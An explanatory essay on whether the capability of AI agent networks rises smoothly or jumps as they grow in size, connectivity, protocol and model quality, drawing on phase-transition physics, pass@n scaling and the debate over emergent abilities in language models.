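# Whether the capability of AI agent networks grows smoothly or jumps with size and connectivity

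## What it means for a group of AI agents to improve smoothly or to jump

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that acts over several steps and can exchange messages with other agents. It often uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Developers now often run agents in groups, and a group can sometimes finish work that none of its members could alone. A group's collective capability is how well it performs as a whole on a stated set of tasks at a stated cost. This capability might rise gradually as the group gains members and connections, or change abruptly at some point. The difference affects how much warning people would have before a network of agents could do something new, including something dangerous.

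*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive skills, could first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. The paper calls this outcome patchwork AGI. In its example, four agents together do a financial analysis that none of them could do alone. Agent A takes the request and splits it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and agent D runs code on those figures to look for trends. Agent A then assembles the summary.

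How many agents combine in this way depends on transaction costs, meaning the time, money and computation needed to find a suitable partner, hand over the work and check the result. When these costs fall, more exchanges become worthwhile and the network grows denser, which makes more combinations of skills possible. Tomašev and colleagues write that the transition to patchwork AGI could be gradual, as skills accumulate across the network, or "rapid and sudden", when a better way of coordinating the existing agents arrives. There may also be no clear moment when patchwork AGI arrives.

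Other researchers at Google also take the collective route seriously. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may come through societies of agents, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts large multi-agent collectives among four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. Neither claim implies a particular speed. The word "emergent" doesn't either, though many people hear it as "sudden". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviours as those exhibited by a system of interacting parts but by none of the parts alone. The four-agent report meets that definition whether the ability appeared overnight or developed through two years of small repairs.

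### The parts of a network

An agent network consists of agents and the links along which they pass messages, work or evidence. An agent's degree is the number of other agents it is linked to, and the mean degree is the average over the network. The protocol is the set of rules for who sends what to whom and how the group settles on an answer, such as a majority vote among agents that don't communicate or a three-round debate. An orchestrator, like agent A above, is an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) write much the same ingredients as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E the environment they share, C the pattern of communication links and Ω the orchestration policy.

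*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a network of 1,000 agents that Anthropic ran in 2026. One lead and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. If we count only the links between the lead and the helpers, the lead has degree 999, each helper has degree 1, and the mean degree is just under 2. But every agent could also read and write a shared database of tasks and notes. If we count the database as a link between all the agents that use it, the mean degree is 999. Because the choice of links changes the mean degree so much, anyone making a claim about the effect of rising connectivity has to state which links they count.

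### Four things that can change

A "jump" means something different depending on whether the number of agents, the links between them, the protocol or the quality of each agent changes.

Agents come in whole numbers, so a group's capability always changes in steps as it grows. A step is a jump if the agent added at that point, say the twentieth, contributes far more than the ones added just before and after it.

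An experimenter can hold the number of agents fixed and raise the mean degree in very small steps. In a network of 1,000 agents, one extra link raises it by 0.002. Mean degree is the closest counterpart to the temperature or pressure that physicists vary, and a jump in this case would be a large change in capability over a tiny range of mean degree.

Unlike size or connectivity, a protocol can't be varied gradually. Switching a group from voting to debate is always abrupt, so a jump can only mean that the results differ greatly. According to Martin, Anthropic's first attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph of the statements that still needed proof, and dozens of agents finished in 11 days. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly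 reports that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they interact as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. The same agents may therefore appear much more capable under one protocol than under another.

Agent quality also changes in steps, with each new model. A resulting jump in the group's performance may have nothing to do with the network, since better agents can make a better group even if they never communicate. To separate the effects of the model and the network, Kim and colleagues held prompts, tools and computing budgets fixed and varied only the coordination structure and the model.

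Outside such experiments, the four tend to change together. Between Anthropic's first Fermat proof in September and the rerun that Martin reports in November, the team grew from dozens of agents to 1,000, a general-purpose database replaced Prove2Me, a researcher stopped directing the work, and the model improved. The agents in the rerun also started with 47 lemmas proved in the first run. The rerun took 28.7 hours instead of 11 days and used two thirds fewer output tokens (the units of text that the models write). Nobody can tell from these two runs how much of the gain came from the larger team.

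### Steep growth, transitions and crossovers

Suppose a group's success rate depends on its mean degree. Growth is steep but smooth if success rises quickly with mean degree, but smaller increases in degree produce proportionally smaller gains. Success might be 12% at a mean degree of 4, 50% at 5 and 88% at 6. Between 4.9 and 5.1 it would then rise from 45% to 55%, and between 4.99 and 5.01 only from 49.5% to 50.5%. The curve has no jump at 5, and in this example adding agents does not make it any steeper.

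A phase transition is a change in a system's overall behaviour at a particular value of some parameter, called the critical point. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) distinguishes two kinds. In a discontinuous (or first-order) transition, the measured quantity jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. A network of agents would have such a transition if 20% of agents held the right answer at every mean degree below 5 and 80% did at every mean degree above it. Any increase in mean degree that crossed 5, however small, would then raise the share of agents with the right answer by 60 percentage points.

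In a continuous transition, the quantity rises from zero without jumping, but its slope changes abruptly where the rise begins. Suppose the share of agents with the right answer is zero up to a mean degree of 5 and, just above 5, equals the square root of the excess over 5. A mean degree of 5.01 then gives 10%, 5.04 gives 20% and 5.25 gives 50%. The first 0.01 increase in mean degree above 5 adds ten percentage points, and the next 0.01 adds only about four.

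A crossover is the smoothed form that a transition takes in a finite system. Majority voting is a simple example. If each agent's chance of independently answering a yes-or-no question correctly rises from 45% to 55%, the chance that the majority is right rises from 37% to 63% with 11 agents, from 16% to 84% with 101, and from under 0.1% to over 99.9% with 1,001. The curve would jump at exactly 50% only with infinitely many agents. Real agents would gain far less. He, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* that copies of one model make correlated errors, so a vote over their answers quickly stops improving as agents are added.

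### Why no finite network is perfectly sharp

The rounding follows from a short argument that Kadanoff gives for the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Physicists derive the grid's bulk properties from the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, with one term for every possible arrangement of the magnets. A finite grid has finitely many arrangements, and a finite sum of smooth, positive terms is smooth and positive, so its logarithm is smooth too. A break can appear only if the sum is infinite.

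With a fixed number of agents and a limit on the length of their messages, the chance of success varies smoothly with the probabilities that govern the links and the replies, because it is a finite sum over possible conversations and each term varies smoothly. This holds for the average over many runs. In a single run, one added link can join two halves of a network that had no contact before and change whether the group succeeds. The smoothness also depends on randomness in the agents' behaviour. A program that approves a plan only when its score exceeds 0.8 switches at exactly 0.8 in a group of any size, but that jump comes from a line of code and is little evidence about collective behaviour.

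Physicists can usually ignore the rounding because ordinary matter has so many parts. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) puts the typical number at about 10²³ and notes that random fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number. The fluctuations are therefore a few parts in a trillion of the total for a piece of matter, but about 3% for 1,000 independent agents. The paper still argues that a large finite system can have a phase transition in a useful sense, which it tests by comparing systems of increasing size to see whether their behaviour converges on that of the infinite system. For agents, this means measuring the same curve with 10, 100 and 1,000 of them. It is reasonable to call the change a transition if the curve keeps steepening around one point as the group grows, but just steep growth if the slope stays the same.

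A system stops approaching a sharp change once influence spans the whole system. *Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) describes this using the correlation length, which is roughly the distance over which the parts of a system vary together. When the correlation length becomes comparable with the size of the system, the system stops behaving like an infinite one. In a single group chat of ten agents, influence probably spans the whole group from the start.

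A curve can also be rounded because the agents already lean towards one answer. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed language-model agents on a square grid, where each answered yes or no after seeing the answers of its four nearest neighbours. The experiment varied the randomness of the models' output. In all three models tested, the agents lined up mainly because of the model's existing bias towards one answer, and much less because of their neighbours' influence. De Nobili classes the results as crossovers rather than genuine phase transitions. In the Ising model, a constant external bias like this removes the phase transition, so a larger grid would probably not sharpen the curve.

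### Steepness, surprise and consequences

People who argue about jumps often fail to separate whether the curve is steep, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether the change matters in practice. In research on single language models, an "emergent ability" is one that smaller models lack, larger ones have, and extrapolation did not predict, so the term combines steepness with surprise.

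Steep changes can be predictable. The voting curve for 1,001 agents is extremely steep, but anyone with the formula can draw it in advance. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives how many neighbours each agent in a search team needs for wrong hypotheses to die out faster than they multiply. On the same task, agents that followed fixed rules matched the prediction closely, while agreement for language-model agents was mixed.

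Gradual changes can be hard to predict, and how hard depends partly on what is being predicted. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 260 combinations of task, language model and coordination structure, and in cross-validation it accounted for only about 37% of the variation in performance. The model was much better at predicting which coordination structure would work best, which it got right for 87% of the combinations held back from the fit.

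The practical importance of an improvement can differ from its size on a chart. A rise from 98% to 99.9% is hardly visible, but it cuts failures by a factor of twenty and may decide whether an owner lets the network run unattended. A leap from 1% to 10% on a set of puzzles may change nothing outside the laboratory. This matters for safety measures because one of the triggers that Tomašev and colleagues suggest for automatic restrictions is a sudden spike in benchmark success, and a slow climb to the same level would not set it off.

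Researchers hold several views on how collective capability grows, some of them compatible. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that general intelligence can consist of an "archipelago" of specialised experts, accumulated gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues, as summarised in *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024), attribute many apparent leaps in language models' abilities to the benchmarks used to measure them. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives a sharp threshold for groups with limited resources and suggests that such thresholds may be common in AI systems. He and colleagues argue that interaction brings a net benefit when the facts agents pass to one another are worth more than the tokens needed to coordinate them. Kim and colleagues consider the fit between the coordination structure and the task much more important than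 the number of agents.

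## The case for smooth growth: more agents are more attempts

The simplest thing an extra agent can add is another attempt. Suppose several agents work on the same problem without exchanging messages, and the group succeeds if at least one of them finds the right answer. If each agent succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@n (or pass@k), is therefore

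pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.02, pass@n is 2% for one agent, about 18% for 10 agents and about 87% for 100.

An agent that joins a group of n makes a difference only if the first n all fail and the newcomer succeeds, so it raises pass@n by p(1 − p)^n. With p = 0.02, the second agent adds 1.96 percentage points, the eleventh 1.63 and the 101st only 0.27. Each agent adds slightly less than the one before, so the curve is concave from the start and no agent can produce a jump.

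Diminishing returns can look like accelerating growth on a chart, because researchers usually plot the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. Going from 1 agent to 10 adds about 16 points and going from 10 to 100 adds nearly 70, so the curve steepens. But the first step adds nine agents and the second adds 90, so the average gain per new agent falls from 1.8 points to less than 0.8.

### Tasks of different difficulty

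A benchmark contains easy and hard tasks, so p varies, and pass@n for the whole benchmark is the average of the curves for the individual tasks. He and colleagues prove that this average is concave too. They also prove that n agents can solve at most n times the share of tasks that one agent solves.

Growth is slower when tasks vary in difficulty. If a third of the tasks have p = 0.5, a third have p = 0.02 and a third have p = 0.0005, the average success rate is about 17% with one agent, 40% with 10, 64% with 100, 80% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds roughly 20 points, because the group finishes one class of tasks and then starts to make progress on the next.

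In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured curves like this with models that are now long out of date. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in open-source software, each attempt was a complete agent run with tools for reading and editing code. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On mathematics and programming problems, they made up to 10,000 attempts per problem, and success rose smoothly, often by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in attempts. The small model Gemma-2B's success rate on competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% to 7.1%.

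Such slow growth looks odd at first, because on any single problem the failure rate (1 − p)^n falls exponentially. With p = 0.02, every 34 additional agents halve it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential fall problem by problem, both on mathematics and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Yet the average failure rate usually fell only as a power law, in proportion to n^(−b) for some constant b. (Strictly, they used the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate once failures are rare.)

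The hardest tasks explain the difference. After n attempts, a group has probably solved any task whose p is well above 1/n, so most of the remaining failures come from tasks with p near or below 1/n. How quickly the average improves therefore depends on how many tasks have a p close to zero. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is C·p^(b−1), the average failure rate for large n is approximately C·Γ(b)·n^(−b), where Γ(b) depends only on b. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) obtains this result by substituting z = pn, which works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) for large n. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies this density of hard tasks.

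When p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the failure rate is exactly 1/(n + 1). A group then needs 99 agents to cut failures to 1% and 999 to cut them to 0.1%. If b is 0.3, a group has to grow tenfold to halve its failures.

The power law doesn't always hold. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak success on Llama 3 8B Instruct rose faster than any power law, because attackers broke every prompt within the allowed attempts and no group of very hard prompts remained. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that, in general, the failure rate falls faster than any power of n if the density of tasks falls off fast enough near p = 0. The success rate is a concave function of n whether or not the power law holds.

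The formula still holds when copies of one model make correlated errors. If all copies share a blind spot, p is close to zero for the tasks in it. Suppose an agent gets half of all answers right. Ten such agents reach 99.9% if p is 0.5 on every task, but stay at 50% if p is 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the other half. Shared mistakes make extra agents less useful, but they don't produce a jump. The blind spots can be large. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues and found that 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced no correct answer on 87 of 140 programming problems.

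Smooth curves can still be hard to extend beyond the data. Singh and Singh asked how precisely the failure rate after 1,000 attempts could be estimated from 16 attempts per problem if the number of problems were unlimited. In four sets of results, the highest failure rate consistent with the data was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest. A problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt and a problem with a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance will both usually show no successes in 16 attempts, but only the first is likely to be solved within a few thousand.

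In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) get better forecasts by assuming that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and by making more attempts at the hardest problems. The data don't fully determine the shape of the distribution, so the assumption can be wrong. Singh and Singh estimate that a forecast of this type put the remaining failure rate on a set of school mathematics problems at least 85 times too low.

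### Choosing among the answers

A group usually has to submit one answer, so it needs some way to pick. He and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing among independent answers can beat pass@n, the probability that at least one agent is right, because the chosen answer must come from one of the agents. The bound covers majority votes and trained judges, including judges that read every agent's reasoning and stated confidence.

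How close a group comes to this ceiling depends on whether it can recognise a correct answer. A group can get close if it has a proof checker or a good set of software tests, but extra attempts may be nearly worthless without such a check. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of mathematics problems and increased the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they used voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) to choose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

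So weak recognition of correct answers flattened the curve in this experiment. This doesn't undermine the case for smooth growth, but it left many correct answers unused. A perfect checker would have raised the score on the same 10,000 attempts from about 41% to 98% with no new agents, and a developer could add such a checker overnight.

An imperfect checker helps less on hard problems. If p, the chance that a single attempt is right, is 0.0005 and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones, about 95% of the answers it accepts are wrong, however many agents take part.

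The ceiling is concave, but a group below it can follow a curve of a different shape. For example, a group might accept an answer only after three agents have found it independently. With p = 0.02, it would succeed about 0.1% of the time with 10 agents, 32% with 100 and 76% with 200. Each new agent adds more than the last until about the hundredth, and less after that, but growth is still gradual because no agent adds more than about 0.6 percentage points. Majority voting has a sharper threshold, but in the agents' accuracy rather than their number.

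### Many small jumps, one smooth total

Repeated attempts make progress on each task gradual. The total number of tasks solved can also grow smoothly when success on each task is abrupt. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, each impossible below some team size and always solved above it. If the required sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 agents, each doubling of the team within that range adds about 100 solved tasks, while going from 100 agents to 101 adds one or two.

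In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this explanation for why neural networks improve smoothly as they grow. In their model, a network either has or lacks each of many separate skills, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the share of cases that depend on the kth skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the avoidable error that remains after n skills is the sum of the shares for all later skills. That sum is roughly proportional to n^(−α), so the error follows a power law even though each skill is gained in a single step.

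They tested the idea on 500 small puzzles. In each one, the network had to tell whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even, and some puzzles appeared far more often than others. Networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, at different points, while the average error fell smoothly. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) later proved a similar result for two-layer networks in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. Each component of the target stays almost unlearned for a long time and is then learned within a short time, while the total error follows a power law.

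Growth is smooth only if no single skill makes up much of the total. With the frequencies that Michaud and colleagues used, the most common puzzle accounts for about a third of all examples and the hundredth most common for about 0.05%. The average therefore rises in a visible step when a model learns the most common puzzle, but not when it learns the hundredth.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues found some words that models learned to predict at one particular model size, but predictions of most words improved at several sizes. They concede that a continuous process might explain the data more simply. Their theoretical model also tends to underestimate how quickly error falls during training, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). Researchers still build on it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive how model size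 and the supply of fresh text jointly limit what a language model learns.

This is an analogy for networks of agents, and it holds only if the thresholds are spread out. Michaud and colleagues note that performance on a task improves sharply when the skills it needs are close together in the order of learning. Removing a shared bottleneck could cause a similar jump across a whole set of tasks. If 300 of the 1,000 tasks fail because agents lose track of long projects, a better shared record might make all 300 succeed at once.

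### When agents use each other's work

The formula for pass@n assumes that each task has a fixed probability p that an attempt succeeds, but interaction between agents changes p. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which later attempts use the results of earlier ones, such as repairing code after seeing which tests failed. Agents in a network routinely use the results of earlier attempts.

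If a job has five parts and an agent has a 2% chance of solving any given part, an agent working alone completes all five about three times in a billion, so 100 independent agents have practically no chance. If the agents can pool the parts they solve, the group needs only one success on each part, and the chance that n agents finish the job is (1 − 0.98^n)^5. That is 0.02% with 10 agents, 10% with 50, 49% with 100 and 92% with 200. Each extra agent adds more than the last until the group has about 80 members. This growth is steep but not a jump, though someone extrapolating from the first ten agents would have expected almost nothing from the next hundred. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes the same effect in single models, where an ability composed of several smoothly improving skills can appear abruptly because the success rates multiply.

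The bound on selection does not apply here, because the group submits an answer that no single agent produced. Groups measured by He and colleagues beat pass@n this way when each agent had different facts.

### One dangerous skill

Average performance can rise smoothly even when a particular skill appears suddenly. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes this point about the quantization model, in which total error can fall steadily while a rare ability appears all at once. If one task in a set of 1,000 goes from impossible to certain, the average rises by only 0.1 percentage points, so someone worried about that task would have to track it separately.

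Progress on a single task is hard to track while success is rare. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026) tests models that turn compiled programs back into readable code. It reports that tasks with a low chance of success are solved in some runs and not in others, while the total number solved changes comparatively little. So a first success on such a task may be luck, and a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

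If agents work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds follows the concave curve as the group grows, even when the task is dangerous. A sudden change therefore has to come from something other than the number of agents, such as a new model. If a new model raises p from one in a million to 2%, a single agent still fails 98% of the time, but the chance that a group of 100 succeeds rises from 0.01% to 87%. An evaluator who gave the new model ten attempts would have about an 82% chance of seeing no successes.

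## The case that sudden jumps come from the way ability is scored

A group's test score can jump while the skills behind it improve steadily. Suppose a task has five parts and counts as solved only if the group gets all five right. A group that gets each part right half the time solves 3% of such tasks, and one that gets each part right 90% of the time solves 59%. Someone who saw only the final scores might think the group had suddenly gained a new ability.

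This argument comes from a debate about single language models that began in 2022. Those models are long out of date, and current ones easily do the sums they got wrong. But the reasoning applies to any ability that researchers score as all or nothing, which is how people often judge a team's work.

### The debate about single models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. It is an ability that appears only in larger models and can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. Typically, performance stays close to random guessing as models grow, then rises well above it past some critical size. Wei and colleagues described this as a phase transition.

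"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of examples. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected its design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

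Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. With L = 5, increasing p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the share of perfect answers from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

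The argument also needs p to improve smoothly as models grow. Here Schaeffer and colleagues relied on scaling laws, which are measurements showing that a model's loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token) falls roughly as a power of its size. If the loss for a model with N parameters is (c/N)^a, for some positive constants a and c, then

p = exp(−(c/N)^a) and p^L = exp(−L·(c/N)^a)

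This formula is smooth, but on a chart the share of perfect answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. The formula is only an approximation because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, real errors aren't independent.

Multiple-choice tests distort progress in another way. A model usually gets full credit for a question if it assigns the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. If it assigns 24% to the right option, 26% to one wrong option and 25% to each of the other two, it scores zero. Moving two percentage points from that wrong option to the right one gives it full marks. The average score on a test jumps only if many questions go from wrong to right at about the same model size.

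To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, performance on four- and five-digit answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they rescored the same answers by counting the tokens that needed to be added, deleted or replaced to correct them, performance improved steadily with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance would predict. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L implies.

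They found the same dependence on scoring in BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics (exact match and the multiple-choice score) accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed by hand. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared. Some of the other jumps may have appeared by chance, since that many tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families produce roughly 90,000 curves to search.

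Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. Networks that labelled handwritten characters improved smoothly on single characters but appeared to jump when they had to label three in a row correctly.

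The formula can even predict some jumps that seemed surprising. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a well-known case in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. A straight line through the first two scores, with model size on the usual logarithmic axis, predicts about 32% for the largest model. If the loss per token instead falls as a power of model size, the first two scores imply about 72%, whatever the length of the answers. Two rounded scores are a weak basis for a forecast, especially one made in hindsight, but most of the apparent jump was implicit in the smaller models' results.

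The same calculation shows that smooth improvement can be fast. Accuracy rose from 8% to 80% as the model grew about thirteenfold, so the loss per token on these sums must have fallen about elevenfold.

Berti and colleagues think the scoring explanation is weaker than Schaeffer and colleagues suggest. If a model answers a sum with 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000, so partial credit may be a poor measure of its arithmetic. They also object that the chart with the extra test problems has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. These objections show that the accuracy of whole answers did rise steeply, but not that the rise was unpredictable, which was the more important part of the original claim.

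They also object that the BIG-Bench survey used a demanding numerical test for emergence. Berti and colleagues report a cutoff of 100, but four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5. The high cutoff casts doubt on the count of 5 metrics out of 39, though the hand-made list, which doesn't depend on it, included only 4.

They also cite tasks such as French–English translation, where performance jumped even under metrics that give partial credit. But BLEU, the usual translation metric, gives no credit when the output and the reference have no four-word sequence in common. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU fell sharply after a slight increase in errors per token, so a jump in BLEU is weak evidence of a jump in ability.

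The two sides agreed more than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were near random. They thought scoring was only part of the explanation, partly because many of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require a long perfect answer. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported cases of emergent abilities came from how the results were analyzed, without claiming that language models can't have such abilities.

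### From tokens to handoffs

In a team of agents, handoffs, where one agent passes work to another, can be treated like tokens. Suppose a job needs k handoffs and succeeds only if all of them do. If each handoff succeeds independently with probability r, the job succeeds with probability r^k.

| Chance that each handoff succeeds (r) | Success on a job with 10 handoffs | Success on a job with 50 handoffs |
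|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

As r rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the short job goes from difficult to routine, and the long job goes from almost certain to fail to more likely than not to succeed. Someone who tested the team only on the long job could easily believe that it had crossed a threshold.

The curve looks less dramatic if we track how often handoffs fail. When failures are rare, r^k is close to e^(−k(1−r)), where k(1−r) is the average number of handoffs that would fail per job. The team succeeds about 10% of the time when that average is 2.3, and about 90% of the time when it is 0.1. To get from 10% to 90%, the team has to cut its failure rate per handoff by a factor of about 20, whether the job has 10 handoffs or 500. If that rate halves every year, the rise takes between four and five years for either job, though it starts later for the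 longer one.

The curve plotted against r itself gets steeper as jobs get longer, but the steep part also moves towards r = 1. As job length grows without limit, success falls to zero for any r below 1. So the formula has no critical reliability below 1 at which long jobs suddenly become possible.

More agents don't cause an upward jump in this model either. If a larger team splits the same job into more pieces, k rises, and the success rate falls smoothly unless the handoffs become more reliable. With r = 0.95, it falls from 60% with 10 handoffs to 36% with 20 and 8% with 50. A sharp improvement has to come from a protocol that needs fewer handoffs or from a higher r, perhaps because the agents are better or can repair one another's mistakes.

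This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that handoffs fail independently. Suppose r is 0.99 on half of the jobs and 0.81 on the other half, perhaps because some jobs involve an unfamiliar file format. The average is still 0.90, but the team completes about 30% of jobs with 50 handoffs, not the 0.5% that the formula gives for the average. The completion rate would also rise more gradually, because the easy jobs become feasible long before the hard ones.

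### How small tests hide progress

A test with 100 jobs can't show a success rate between zero and 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test, and it makes jumps under all-or-nothing scoring look even more abrupt.

Suppose a team's handoffs improve from r = 0.80 to 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Its true success rate on jobs with 50 handoffs then rises from 0.0014% to 0.03%, 0.5%, 8% and 61%. An evaluator who tries 100 jobs at each stage will almost certainly see no successes at the first two stages, probably none at the third, and about 8 and 61 at the last two. The ability seems to appear after r = 0.90, although the success rate has already risen about 360-fold by then. With 10,000 jobs at each stage, the evaluator would see about 0, 3, 50, 770 and 6,050 successes, and the trend would be visible much earlier.

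If a team fails all 100 jobs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). On jobs with 50 handoffs, a 3% success rate corresponds to a per-handoff reliability, r, of about 0.93. The team might therefore need only six more percentage points of per-handoff reliability to succeed most of the time.

Scoring each handoff gives much more information from the same test. If r is 0.90 and each job stops at its first failure, 100 jobs contain about 1,000 attempted handoffs, enough to estimate r to within about two percentage points. But most of those attempts come early in the job. Only about 2 jobs in 100 would reach the fortieth handoff, so an evaluator could miss an unusually hard step near the end. Starting some jobs from a prepared halfway point can address this. It is unclear how well such measurements can support a forecast, since successes at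 the hardest steps may also be rare.

Gaps between the sizes tested can also make gradual improvement look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues had no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so any improvement across that 26-fold range would show up as a single step. A study that compares teams of 1, 10 and 100 agents has the same problem. Plotting size on a logarithmic horizontal axis can also create an apparent take-off.

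### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes testing the scoring explanation by rescoring a supposedly emergent ability with a continuous measure, such as the probability of the right answer. If the explanation is right, a curve fitted to the results below the apparent threshold should predict where the jump occurs. If the continuous measure itself has a break, all-or-nothing scoring can't be the cause.

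Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for such breaks. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of tasks. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the average loss per token on the text used for training, rather than against model size. Scores on eight of the sets improved from the start. On the other four, two of school mathematics and two of exam questions, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

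For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, and the turning point remained. They also showed that the Brier score can improve smoothly without any progress on the task. On questions with four options, a model that always gives option A 100% scores 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is better because lower scores are better, but neither model's answers depend on the question. They suspect that this affected the LaMDA results, and that only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the rescored tasks.

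Du and colleagues make a good case that some abilities can't be extrapolated from weaker models, even with a continuous metric. Their case for suddenness is weaker. Once performance rises above guessing, it climbs gradually, so the curve bends as it would in a continuous transition. The loss value of 2.2 also has no general meaning, since losses are comparable only between models that train on the same text and split it into tokens the same way.

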